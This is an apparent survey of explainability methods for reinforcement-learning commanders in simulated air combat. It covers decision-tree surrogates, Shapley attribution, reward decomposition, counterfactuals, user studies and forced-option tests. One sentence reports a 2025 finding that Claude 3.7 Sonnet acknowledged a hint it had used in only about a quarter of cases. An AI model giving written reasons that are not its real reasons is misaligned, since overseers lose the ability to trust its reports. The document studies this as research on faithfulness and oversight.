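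In the study of answers, 21 people predicted what the agents would do. For "why not" questions, they read an explanation of why a task had failed on one map and then made a prediction for another. Their predictions were significantly better with the new answers for all three kinds of question, with very large effects of 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations. They also rated the new answers higher on all seven scales and took no longer to respond.

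This is stronger evidence than ratings alone, but the comparison was weak. The researchers built the alternative explanations from single-agent methods, which leave out how agents depend on each other, and then asked users about those dependencies. Neither study included a group without any explanation, so the results don't show how much either kind helps. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same authors, also reports that users answered more questions correctly, in that case for agents under central control.

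Adapting the method to the IDSIA commanders would require different events, because attack, engage and defend have no moment of completion. The inspector could use switches instead, and ask "When does an F-16 start to defend?" The simulator has a single clock, so the order of events within a battle is always known, and there would be fewer "may" conditions. Someone would still have to choose the yes-or-no features, such as "a second opponent is within 5 km", and the answer could include only those features. The list has to be short, because the worst-case number of steps in the search roughly triples with each added feature, from about 26,000 for ten features to over a billion for twenty.

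### Commanders that are readable from the start

All of these methods approximate a commander network, which still chooses the behaviour. The alternative is to use a commander that a person can read, and to keep neural networks only for the control policies that fly the aircraft.

*ConceptTree* (2026) does this for robot arms. A neural network turns camera images into values for named concepts, a decision tree uses these values to pick a skill from a fixed list, and a low-level policy carries out the skill. The tree receives concept values from consecutive steps, so it can respond to change without a hidden memory. A reader can follow how the tree picks a skill, but still has to trust that each concept's value matches its name. The IDSIA commanders would avoid this problem because their inputs are already distances, speeds and angles.

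NEXUS, the system in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), uses a high-level policy that combines symbolic rules with neural components and takes a list of the objects in a scene as input. It picks a skill at every time step, without waiting for the previous one to end, so one set of rules determines both when a skill starts and when it stops. An inspector then has only that set of rules to explain, but the policy has to make a decision at every step. NEXUS also keeps each skill's reward separate from the reward for the overall task, so that the skills remain distinct. The paper also cites work in which symbolic planners choose among the low-level policies. A planner picks an action because its written effects lead towards a written goal, so the reason for each choice is explicit. However, someone has to describe those effects correctly, which is difficult when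 an opponent is trying to prevent them.

Other researchers have turned policies into programs or state machines. Verma and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs to drive a simulated racing car. These programs could drive more smoothly than neural policies and transfer more easily to new tracks. Koul and colleagues (2019) extracted state machines from networks with memory. One machine, with three memory states and ten kinds of observation, played the video game Pong perfectly. A state machine might suit the two-dimensional commanders better than a tree, because it would represent their memory explicitly.

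Language models can also choose from a menu of skills. In 2022, Google's SayCan had a language model rate how useful each of a robot's skills would be for a request, then multiplied that rating by a learned estimate of whether the skill would succeed in the current situation. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* describes a more recent system, SCALAR, which carries out skills in a fixed, planned order. This is easy to read but of little use in a dogfight. A language-model commander could give a written reason for each choice, but that may not be the real reason. When Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one. Speed is another obstacle, because the three-dimensional commander may have to make many choices each second.

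### What readability costs in performance

Published results mostly suggest that using trees reduces performance only slightly, but they come from simple tasks. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) lists several tree-based policies that performed about as well as deep reinforcement learning, among them the cascading decision trees of Ding and colleagues. The review doesn't give the size of any gap. Bastani and colleagues reported that VIPER's trees matched the original networks in all three of their control tasks, two versions of Pong and a pole balanced on a cart. These tasks involve few objects and no teammates.

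Teams are harder, because one agent's mistake changes what the others should do. MAVIPER (Milani and colleagues, 2022) grows all the agents' trees together, taking into account the other agents' expected actions. Its agents coordinated better than agents whose trees were grown separately.

For a commander like IDSIA's, an outside inspector could directly measure how much the win rate falls when a decision tree replaces the network. The control policies are frozen, so only the commander has to change, and it has just three options. The inspector would fit the tree with DAgger, let it command 1,000 battles, and compare its win rate with the network's in another 1,000. At a win rate near 64%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the test would detect a five-point loss but probably not a two-point one. It would also be worth testing the designers' rule as a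 commander, with "fight the nearest opponent" as the default in situations the rule doesn't cover. If its win rate came close to the network's, there would be little reason to keep the network.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

The best-known argument for readable models is by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the model either.

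Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that a surrogate can depend on race even if the original doesn't, for instance because the original uses age in a way the surrogate fails to capture. Similarly, a tree could split on speed when the commander's choice depends on distance.

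Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are few and meaningful, she writes, simple and complex models often perform about equally well after careful work on the data. A short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also gives a general argument that if many different models fit the data nearly equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The IDSIA commander seems a good candidate for a simple model, with 34 named inputs and three options. Flying the aircraft is less promising, because it requires continuous control of several surfaces at once.

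Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a large decision tree or a linear model with many inputs can be as hard to follow as a compact neural network. Rudin's argument therefore applies only if a tree small enough to read also performs well, and nobody has shown that yet for air combat.

People may also not make good use of a readable model. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more sensibly, and they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. An operator who sees the commander's whole tree on the screen could have the same difficulty, especially when the commander makes several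 decisions per second. A tree may therefore be more useful to an after-action analyst or a certifier than to an operator during a battle.

Rudin's objection also matters less when nobody relies on the surrogate as the final answer. An inspector who uses a tree to find suspicious conditions, and then tests each one on the commander itself, can tolerate a tree that is sometimes wrong. Those errors are not acceptable if a certifier approves the system because the tree looks reasonable. In that case it would be safer to use the tree as the commander and accept any loss in performance.

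## Explaining a single switch

Suppose the F-16 commander in the three-dimensional version switches from defend to attack for an aircraft. The nearest opponent is 2 km away and almost straight ahead, and a second opponent is 6 km away. The commander gives attack a probability of 0.90, and engage and defend 0.05 each. An after-action analyst wants to know why it picked attack now rather than defend.

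In this invented case, a surrogate tree would give a quick but approximate answer. Four other methods use the commander itself or its results. One identifies the inputs that raised the probability of attack, another estimates the rewards each option was likely to bring, a third measures how often each option succeeded in similar situations, and the fourth finds the smallest change that would have made the commander pick defend.

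### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one choice. A common score is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine that the players join one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in payoff when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining:

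$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

F is the set of all players, C is a group that joins before player i, and v(C) is that group's payoff. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the players in C come before i.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat an agent's inputs as the players. The payoff is the probability of an action when the agent knows only some of its inputs. Suppose the commander has just two, "near" (the nearest opponent is close) and "facing" (the aircraft's nose points at that opponent):

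| Known inputs | Probability of attack | Probability of defend |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Near | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Facing | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The probability of attack rises by 0.20 if near is added first and by 0.40 if it is added after facing, so near's Shapley value is the average, 0.30. Facing raises the probability by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added after near, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, which is the whole rise from 0.40 to 0.90.

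On its own, closeness raises the probability by 0.20, and the opponent being ahead raises it by 0.10. When the opponent is both near and ahead, the probability rises by another 0.20 on top of these effects, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two inputs. Closeness therefore scores 0.30, which is more than it would add on its own.

The analyst also asked about attack *rather than defend*, which requires the scores for defend as well. Near lowers the probability of defend by 0.075 on average, and facing lowers it by 0.175. When these are combined with the effects on attack, each input increases attack's lead over defend by 0.375. The two inputs therefore matter equally for the choice between attack and defend, although near matters more for attack by itself.

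Beechey and colleagues prove that Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores must add up to the total change in probability. Inputs with the same effect must get the same score, and inputs with no effect must get zero. If a policy is a random mixture of two others, its scores must be the same mixture of their scores. The conditions are reasonable, but they don't define what it means for an input to be unknown.

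### What replaces an unknown input

A network can't run with an input missing, so the inspector has to choose a replacement. Beechey and colleagues show how much this choice matters with the example of a vehicle at a junction, where a road sign gives the direction and distance to its destination. One version follows the direction and ignores the distance. Another turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". When the whole sign is visible, both turn right every time. In the first version, direction scores 0.5 and distance scores 0. In the second, each scores 0.25. The scores differ only because the two versions are assumed to act differently when part of the sign is hidden.

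The simplest replacement is a fixed number such as zero, but nothing in an agent's input would mark that number as a missing value. The commander's scaled inputs run from −1 to 1, so zero would stand for an ordinary distance or angle.

The inspector can instead fill the gap with many values from the log, run the network on each and average the results. If these values come from the whole log, some combinations will be impossible, such as an opponent 1 km away whose coordinates place it 20 km away. Beechey and colleagues mostly use values from situations that match the known inputs. This avoids impossible combinations but can give credit to an input that the network doesn't use.

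Suppose the probability of attack depends only on distance, and is 0.40 on average and 0.90 when the opponent is near. Suppose also that slow aircraft always have an opponent nearby, so that the probability is 0.90 whether speed, distance or both are known. Distance and speed then split the increase of 0.50 equally and score 0.25 each. If the unknown readings were instead filled in with values from the whole log, distance would score 0.50 and speed 0. An inspector needs these second scores to learn what the commander responds to. Someone who wants to know which readings help to predict its choice could use either distance or speed.

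The replacement values also set the baseline, which is the probability of an action when none of the inputs are known. At three a side, the MA-SPO commander picked attack in 76% of its decisions. If its average probability of attack is also about 0.76, a decision with a probability of 0.80 leaves only 0.04 to divide among the inputs, and all the scores could be tiny even though the commander clearly prefers attack. The scores would then explain only why attack was slightly more likely than usual. To explain why the commander didn't defend, the inspector could take the replacement values from decisions in which it defended.

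Computing exact Shapley values for the 34 inputs of the May 2025 commander would require evaluating more than 17 billion combinations. Grouping the inputs by aircraft reduces this to 32, because the observation covers only five aircraft. Grouping also keeps together most of the numbers that depend on one another. But it loses detail, since a high score for "opponent 2" doesn't show whether its distance or its heading mattered.

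### What attribution scores can support

The inspector should apply attribution to the probabilities of the options rather than to the critic's output, even though the critic's single number is easy to work with. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that attribution scores for a value function explain a prediction, not the agent's performance. The IDSIA critics also receive more information than the commander, so attribution scores for them could point to an aircraft that the commander never observed.

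Scores for a choice also do not explain its result. In the junction example, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but does not affect the length of the journey, because both routes are equally long. Similarly, an input could switch the commander from engage to attack when either would have led to a kill. Beechey and colleagues define separate scores for outcomes, but these take more work. The method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first needs a trained model of how the agent behaves with missing inputs, which adds computation.

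In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025) use attribution to display the inputs that influenced StarCraft II agents' recent decisions. They report that this helped them identify behaviours such as fleeing and selecting targets, which are close to those of the IDSIA aircraft. But recognising a familiar pattern in the display doesn't establish that the highlighted inputs caused it.

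A better check is to remove an input and measure the effect. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this for agents that defend a computer network. The input showing whether an attacker had gained access had the highest Shapley scores, and removing it caused the largest changes in reward. The agents' previous action had the lowest scores, but removing it still affected performance noticeably, so a low score is weak evidence that an input doesn't matter.

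Some networks also contain attention layers, which combine information about several objects using weights that add up to 1. If the weight is 0.7 for one opponent and 0.3 for another, the commander didn't necessarily act mainly because of the first. The weights show only how much of each opponent's information enters the mixture at that layer, not whether the information favoured attack or defend, and later layers may barely use it. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these findings don't rule out every use of attention as an explanation, and that whether attention counts as one depends on what the explanation is for. An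 inspector with a simulator doesn't have to settle this dispute, and can move the opponent with the weight of 0.7 and run the network again to see whether the choice depends on it.

The same caution applies to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence an agent's choice. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed studies that used these maps and found that the studies' conclusions were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They then tested such conclusions on Atari games by changing what was in the game. They recommend using the maps for exploration, which for a commander would mean treating a high saliency score as a hypothesis to test.

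### Splitting the expected reward

Attribution can show that closeness favoured attack, but not what attacking was likely to gain. Reward decomposition addresses this by dividing the value of each option according to the kind of reward. If the reward at each step is a sum of several types, then so is the expected return:

$$Q(s,o) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,o)$$

Here Q_c(s, o) is the expected return from rewards of type c alone after option o in state s. For the switch to attack, the values might be:

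| | Kills | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +2.4 | −1.5 | +0.9 |
| Defend | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Attack minus defend | +2.1 | −1.3 | +0.8 |

Attack leads by 0.8 because its advantage in kills outweighs its disadvantage in losses. The total alone does not show how risky attack is. The three-dimensional commander receives −5 for a loss, so if we ignore discounting, attack's −1.5 corresponds to a 30% chance of losing the aircraft, and the alternative's −0.2 to a 4% chance. An operator might agree that attack has the higher total and still reject that risk.

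The table also shows how much the choice depends on the designers' weights. If later choices stayed the same, raising the loss penalty from 5 to about 8 would make the two options equal.

In the two-dimensional version of May 2025, the extra reward of 0.1 for choices the designers considered correct could be a separate reward type. The inspector could then check whether "fight" ranks first because of the kills it is likely to bring or because of this extra reward.

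Since the IDSIA critics don't value each option separately, the inspector would have to estimate the decomposed values from recorded battles, for example with one network per type of reward and this update:

$$Q_c(s,o) \leftarrow Q_c(s,o) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma^k Q_c(s',o') - Q_c(s,o)\right]$$

The option o′ is the one the commander picks next, and it must be the same for every type. If each network used its own best next option, the estimate for kills might be based on constant attacking and the estimate for losses on constant fleeing. No single way of flying could produce both, so their sum would be meaningless.

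A serious objection to explaining the IDSIA commanders' choices this way is that the decomposed values would be an outside estimate of what follows from each option, whereas an agent that picks the action with the highest total uses them to decide. A commander might pick attack even where the estimates favour defend, because its training was imperfect or the estimates are wrong. The decomposition would then describe whether attack was a good choice, but not why the commander made it.

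### Reward decomposition in air combat

Saldiran and colleagues avoid this objection because their agent chooses its actions from the decomposed values. They simulate one-on-one combat in two dimensions, simplifying an earlier three-dimensional environment to make the agent easier to explain. The agent has nine actions, which change its speed, its heading, both or neither. Its reward has three parts: pointing at the opponent, being behind it and keeping a suitable distance. A separate network estimates the value of each part, and the agent takes the action whose three values have the highest sum.

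In one example, the opponent is in front of the aircraft and within range, and the agent slows down and turns right. The values for pointing at the opponent and for staying behind it are higher than the value for distance, so Saldiran and colleagues conclude that the agent chose the manoeuvre mainly for its effect on the angles. This conclusion is uncertain because the values were very similar for all nine actions, and a part can have a high value for every action without favouring any of them. Explaining the choice requires comparing each part's value between actions, as in the table for attack and defend.

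The similarity was still useful. Saldiran and colleagues had expected a much lower value for speeding up while turning right, because that would put the aircraft in front of its opponent. The decomposition revealed a possible flaw in the agent's estimates, which they could not have seen from its choice of action alone.

*Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* introduced this kind of explanation, but it was hard to follow in a moving simulation because the values could change suddenly. In 2024 the same researchers therefore averaged the values over tactical regions, such as all positions from which the aircraft has the advantage. The regions also allow a consistency test. An opponent on the left and one at the same angle on the right pose mirror-image problems, so the agent's expectations should match, and differences between such regions point to gaps in what it learned. An inspector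 could apply the same test to a commander without any decomposition, by mirroring a recorded observation and comparing the probabilities.

The study explains the tactics of an agent whose actions are small changes in speed and heading. It does not explain a commander's switches, because nothing in the system chooses between behaviours. The only evidence that the explanations work is a set of worked examples.

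*Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) comes closer, with an upper level that sets goals and a lower level that moves towards them. The study divides the lower level's reward into one part for navigation and one for avoiding obstacles. Rietz and colleagues argue that an explanation of a single movement is ambiguous unless the reader knows the current goal. For example, a sharp left turn means something different when the goal is to attack than when it is to defend. The goal helps to explain the movement, but the upper level's choice of goal remains unexplained.

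### Counting past successes

An expected return of +0.9 means little to someone who has never worked with reinforcement learning. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, replace it with a probability of success, which they obtain by counting:

$$P_s(s,a) = \frac{T_s(s,a)}{T_t(s,a)}$$

T_t is the number of times the agent took action a in state s during training. T_s is the number of those times when the agent went on to reach its goal in the same episode.

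Muñoz and colleagues' agent is a spaceship on a ten-by-ten grid. It has three tasks in a fixed order: escape from a corner with four black holes, collect a shield and enter a wormhole. They trained the tasks separately, for 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 episodes, and made a table of success probabilities for each. A template turns these probabilities into sentences. For example, the generated answer to why the agent didn't go left from a square near the black holes is that going left had a 25% chance of escape and going down had a 60% chance.

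This is easy to understand, but 60% understates the trained agent's chance of escape. The square below lies between two black holes, and moving down from there always leads out, so an agent that has learned the route should escape nearly every time. The figure is lower because it includes mistakes made during training. The researchers set the exploration rate to 0.7, which normally means an agent picks 70% of its moves at random.

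Muñoz and colleagues also averaged the three tables to describe the whole mission. No move in the averaged table has a 100% chance of success, which they consider sensible because no single move guarantees a return home. But the average isn't the probability of completing the mission. If the three tasks had success rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, and all had to succeed in turn, the ship would get home 16% of the time, while the average is 60%. The average also mixes situations that need different answers, since entering the wormhole always succeeds with the shield and always fails without it.

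Since the order of the tasks is fixed, the method explains moves within a task, and there is no choice between tasks to explain. An inspector could still adapt it to the commander by grouping similar decisions in a log from finished training. Suppose that with an opponent within 3 km and straight ahead, the commander picked attack 300 times and got a kill without losing the aircraft in 180 cases. It picked defend 12 times, with 3 successes. The resulting answer, "attack succeeds 60% of the time here and defend 25%", has several weaknesses:

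- With only 12 cases, the standard error of the 25% is at least 12 percentage points.
- A kill is an unfair measure for defend, whose purpose is to get away. With survival as the measure, defend might come out ahead.
- If success meant winning the battle, nearly every option would look good, because the MA-SPO commander wins 90% of its three-a-side battles.
- The commander probably picked defend in the more dangerous of these situations, for instance when a second opponent was close. Defend could therefore have the lower success rate even if attacking in those 12 cases would have been worse.

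More data would reduce the error in the 25%, but it wouldn't remove the bias from comparing different situations. To remove that bias, the inspector needs a forced-option test, which compares the options from the same starting point.

### Finding the smallest change that flips the choice

A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different situation in which the commander would have chosen otherwise. For example: "It would have picked defend if the second opponent had been 3.9 km away instead of 6 km." According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), early work by Wachter and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem for classifiers. Applied to the commander, the problem is to find the changed observation x′ closest to the real observation x that makes defend the most probable option:

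$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(\text{defend} \mid x') > \pi(o \mid x') \;\text{ for every other option } o$$

The function d measures the size of the change. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which generates altered game images, adds that a counterfactual should change only what is relevant to the decision.

The commander suits this method because it has few inputs and only three options. The inspector can move one aircraft at a time and run the network, as for an option map, without simulating a battle. The size of the smallest change that alters the choice also shows how close the decision was. If moving the second opponent by 100 metres is enough to make the commander choose defend, an operator should expect the decision to change soon.

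The answer depends on how d compares different kinds of change. Suppose the commander would have picked defend if the second opponent had been moved by 2.1 km, or if the nearest opponent had been 25° further from the aircraft's nose. If the inspector divides distances by 10 km and angles by 180°, these changes measure 0.21 and 0.14, so the explanation is about the angle. If the inspector divides distances by 50 km instead, they measure 0.04 and 0.14, and the explanation is about the second opponent. Both statements about the commander are true, but the inspector's choice of scales determines which one the operator hears. It would be better to report the smallest change for each aircraft separately.

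### Why the changed situation must be possible

An unrestricted search might change all 34 inputs slightly and reach a combination that no arrangement of aircraft could produce. As with option maps, a switch to defend on such inputs would not show how the commander behaves in battle, so the inspector should change positions, headings and speeds and calculate the inputs from those. The search should also exclude situations that violate the physics of flight, such as a fighter holding level flight at 20 metres per second.

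*RACCER* (2023) sets a stricter standard. It requires that the agent be able to reach the changed state from the current one, because two states can look alike and still be many actions apart. The agent must also be likely to take the actions that lead there. For example, someone might say that an agent would have gone to a door if it had picked up the red key. This explanation is misleading if the agent prefers the blue key and would hardly ever pick up the red one.

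This standard seems too strict for a past switch. The second opponent could have flown a different route and been 3.9 km away at that moment, whether or not it can reach that distance from its current position. Reachability matters if an operator wants to know what would make the commander change its choice next. At a closing speed of 300 metres per second, the second opponent needs seven seconds to come 2.1 km closer. The commander makes more than 40 choices in that time, and every other aircraft moves. The counterfactual is therefore a poor forecast, even though it correctly describes the original decision.

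Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied them only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares "factual" and "counterfactual" actions in a simulated fighter, but it changes the action and not the situation. A chart shows the average reward over 1,000 evaluation episodes for the actions the agent chose and for alternatives. Slowing down, for example, brought lower rewards. These averages help explain the agent's general preferences, but they don't identify what in a particular situation led to a particular choice.

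### Whether explanations help people predict an agent

All of these methods produce something that looks like an answer, but it may not help a person understand the agent better. The most detailed study of whether it does, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), tested saliency maps and reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map at each decision. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for six types of expected reward, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before they saw the explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

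The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group, but neither explanation achieved this alone. Because of random moves during training, the agent's values included large penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight people noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

Prediction accuracy varied greatly between decisions and didn't improve with practice in any group. On three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants wrote that they had tried to take everything into account and got confused. The people with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined, although they had eight minutes for almost every decision.

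Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found reward decomposition useful for identifying an agent's priorities. Adding a summary of the agent's behaviour in decisive situations helped further when the agents' preferences differed only slightly.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a game situation with an explanation and picked one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

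| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, but their answers with it were little better than guesses. When they said they were very confident in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21% of the time. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks rely on different features for the same goal, so a map can lead people to a particular wrong answer.

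Since the videos helped, replays of earlier decisions with similar inputs, shown alongside the switch in question, might also help an after-action analyst. Even with the videos, though, people were wrong almost half the time.

Explanations in words can do better when the task is to predict the next action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Those who read explanations from the paper's method, which uses a language model, were significantly more accurate than those with no explanation. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of participants who read explanations by human experts.

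### Trust without understanding

Explanations raise people's trust in a system much more easily than they raise people's accuracy. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of software that searches for good settings, trust scores rose significantly whether participants got rules, pictures or text. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which how explainable people found a system correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept a system's errors.

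This makes studies based on ratings hard to interpret. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants gave cause-and-effect diagrams an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand what the agents were doing, and 4.00 for letting them anticipate the agents' next moves. Anticipating moves is the right ability to study, but the rating measures whether people believe they have it, and the Ms. Pacman results show how wrong such beliefs can be.

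For a commander, the obvious test is to have people predict the next option. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent may take thousands of actions, so predicting them one at a time can miss its larger aims. It suggests asking people to predict the agent's goal for the next handful of actions, which is roughly what attack, engage and defend represent. Each option should appear equally often in the test, because otherwise someone who always answered "attack" would score well.

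A control group should see the same battles without explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used this comparison for a different task, in which people had to identify what had caused an agent's failure. That is closer to an analyst's job after a bad switch. Some of the explanations should be deliberately wrong, to test whether people notice the errors or simply become more confident.

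## Testing whether the names and explanations are true

Someone who can predict that the commander will pick "attack" may still not know what the aircraft will do under that name. In replays of the two-dimensional battles of May 2025, Selmonaj and colleagues noticed aircraft fleeing while the fight policy was active, for example when their team heavily outnumbered the opponents. They call this a possible "fail case" because the aircraft left the map when they should have kept fighting, and because only the commander should decide when to break off. They don't report how often it happened.

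The opposite mismatch is also possible, because the escape policy can shoot down opponents even though it gets no reward for doing so. For three-dimensional combat, Selmonaj and colleagues write that aircraft should destroy opponents only in attack mode, but a small penalty per shot is all that discourages the engage and defend policies from firing.

### Why a name can be wrong

A policy is named after what its designers rewarded in training. Training adjusts the network to earn more of that reward in the situations that come up, which for the fight policy were two-against-two battles. In a battle of five against one, the network still outputs a heading, a speed and a decision to fire, but training never corrected those outputs for such battles. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest this is the likely cause of the policy's poor decisions there, and they expect other unusual situations to reveal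 more.

The fight policy loses 5 for leaving the map but only 2 for getting shot down, so fleeing off the map is poor even by the policy's own reward and probably wasn't a good tactic that the designers had overlooked. Another possible cause is that the policy also loses 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft, which makes firing risky when several teammates surround one opponent. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

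They tested a version of the fight policy with an added penalty for friendly fire. It hit fewer teammates, but more battles ended in draws, which they interpret as more cautious behaviour. An operator's screen would show "fight" for both versions despite this difference in behaviour.

### Labelling behaviour without seeing the option

An inspector can check the names by comparing the active option with what the aircraft visibly did. The inspector splits each recorded flight into segments wherever the active option changes and hides the option names. A person or a program then labels each segment using only the trajectory and the shots fired.

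The inspector should write the labelling rules in advance and exclude very short runs. A single activation in the three-dimensional version may last only 0.15 seconds, which is too short to show any intention. Even a run of a few seconds can be misleading, because an aircraft that has flown past its opponent moves away from it before turning back to attack again. If two people often label the same stretch differently, the rules are too vague.

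This invented table shows the result for 1,000 stretches:

| Active option | Closes in and fires | Manoeuvres without firing | Moves away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 610 | 110 | 40 | 760 |
| Engage | 30 | 150 | 20 | 200 |
| Defend | 2 | 4 | 34 | 40 |

The names look fairly reliable from the rows, since aircraft move away in 85% of defend stretches and only 5% of attack stretches. But attack is so much more common than defend that, of the 94 stretches in which an aircraft moved away, 40 happened under attack and only 34 under defend. An operator who saw an aircraft retreat and assumed the commander had picked defend would be wrong 64% of the time.

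Attack stretches without shots are expected, because the attack policy also learns to approach. The more important mismatches are the 40 attack stretches that looked like retreats and the two defend stretches with shots. The inspector should replay these and look for something they have in common, such as uneven teams.

An inspector can also test the fight policy's name without the commander. The group's public code, *Heterogeneous Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering*, lets a user run the control policies alone with any number of aircraft on each side. The inspector could give every aircraft the fight policy, vary the team sizes and count how many aircraft flee.

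### Forced-option tests

The table shows what each policy did in the situations where the commander picked it. A forced-option test shows what the other policies would have done in the same situation:

1. Save the complete state at a decision point, including every aircraft's motion and ammunition, the options in use, any memory in the networks and the state of the random-number generator. If the simulator can't save all of this, replay the battle from the start with the same seed and the same recorded choices.
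2. Restart from that state and impose attack for a fixed time, such as five seconds. Then let the commander choose again.
3. Do the same with engage and with defend.
4. Repeat each run many times with different random numbers, using the same set of random numbers for all three options.
5. Compare kills, losses and shots, using measures chosen in advance.

The repetitions are necessary because hits are partly random and other aircraft may sample their options. With 400 independent runs per option, the standard error of a difference between two success rates near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. Sharing the random numbers between options usually reduces this error.

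How long the option is imposed also affects the result. Imposing it for a single activation tests the commander's actual decision, but 0.15 seconds of flight may change almost nothing. Imposing it for five seconds makes the differences clearer but tests a commitment the commander never made, so the inspector should try several lengths.

These tests can also separate a wrong choice by the commander from poor execution by a control policy. Suppose the commander picked attack and the enemy then shot the aircraft down. The inspector restarts from the moment of the choice and measures how often the aircraft survives the next 20 seconds. A fourth set of runs uses a simple hand-written escape rule in place of the control policies. The rows show four possible results:

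| Attack | Engage | Defend | Hand-written escape | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 55% | 85% | 85% | The commander made a poor choice |
| 35% | 35% | 35% | 85% | The defend policy flies badly here |
| 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | The aircraft was already in serious trouble |
| 85% | 80% | 85% | 85% | The loss was bad luck |

Without the hand-written rule, an inspector could not tell the second result from the third. But the rule may be poor, so an inspector who gets the third result should try a better controller or a human pilot before concluding that nothing could have saved the aircraft.

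Survival alone is an unfair measure of the attack option, because an aircraft that always flees may survive without helping its team win. The inspector should therefore also compare the options by the commander's reward, which includes kills.

Execution needs a separate check, as results for the May 2025 escape policy show. When Selmonaj and colleagues had a whole team use it against the best fight policy, the team evaded successfully in just over half of the battles with up to three aircraft a side. In larger battles, aircraft were more likely to be shot down. The loss of an aircraft soon after the commander picks escape is therefore only weak evidence that the choice was wrong.

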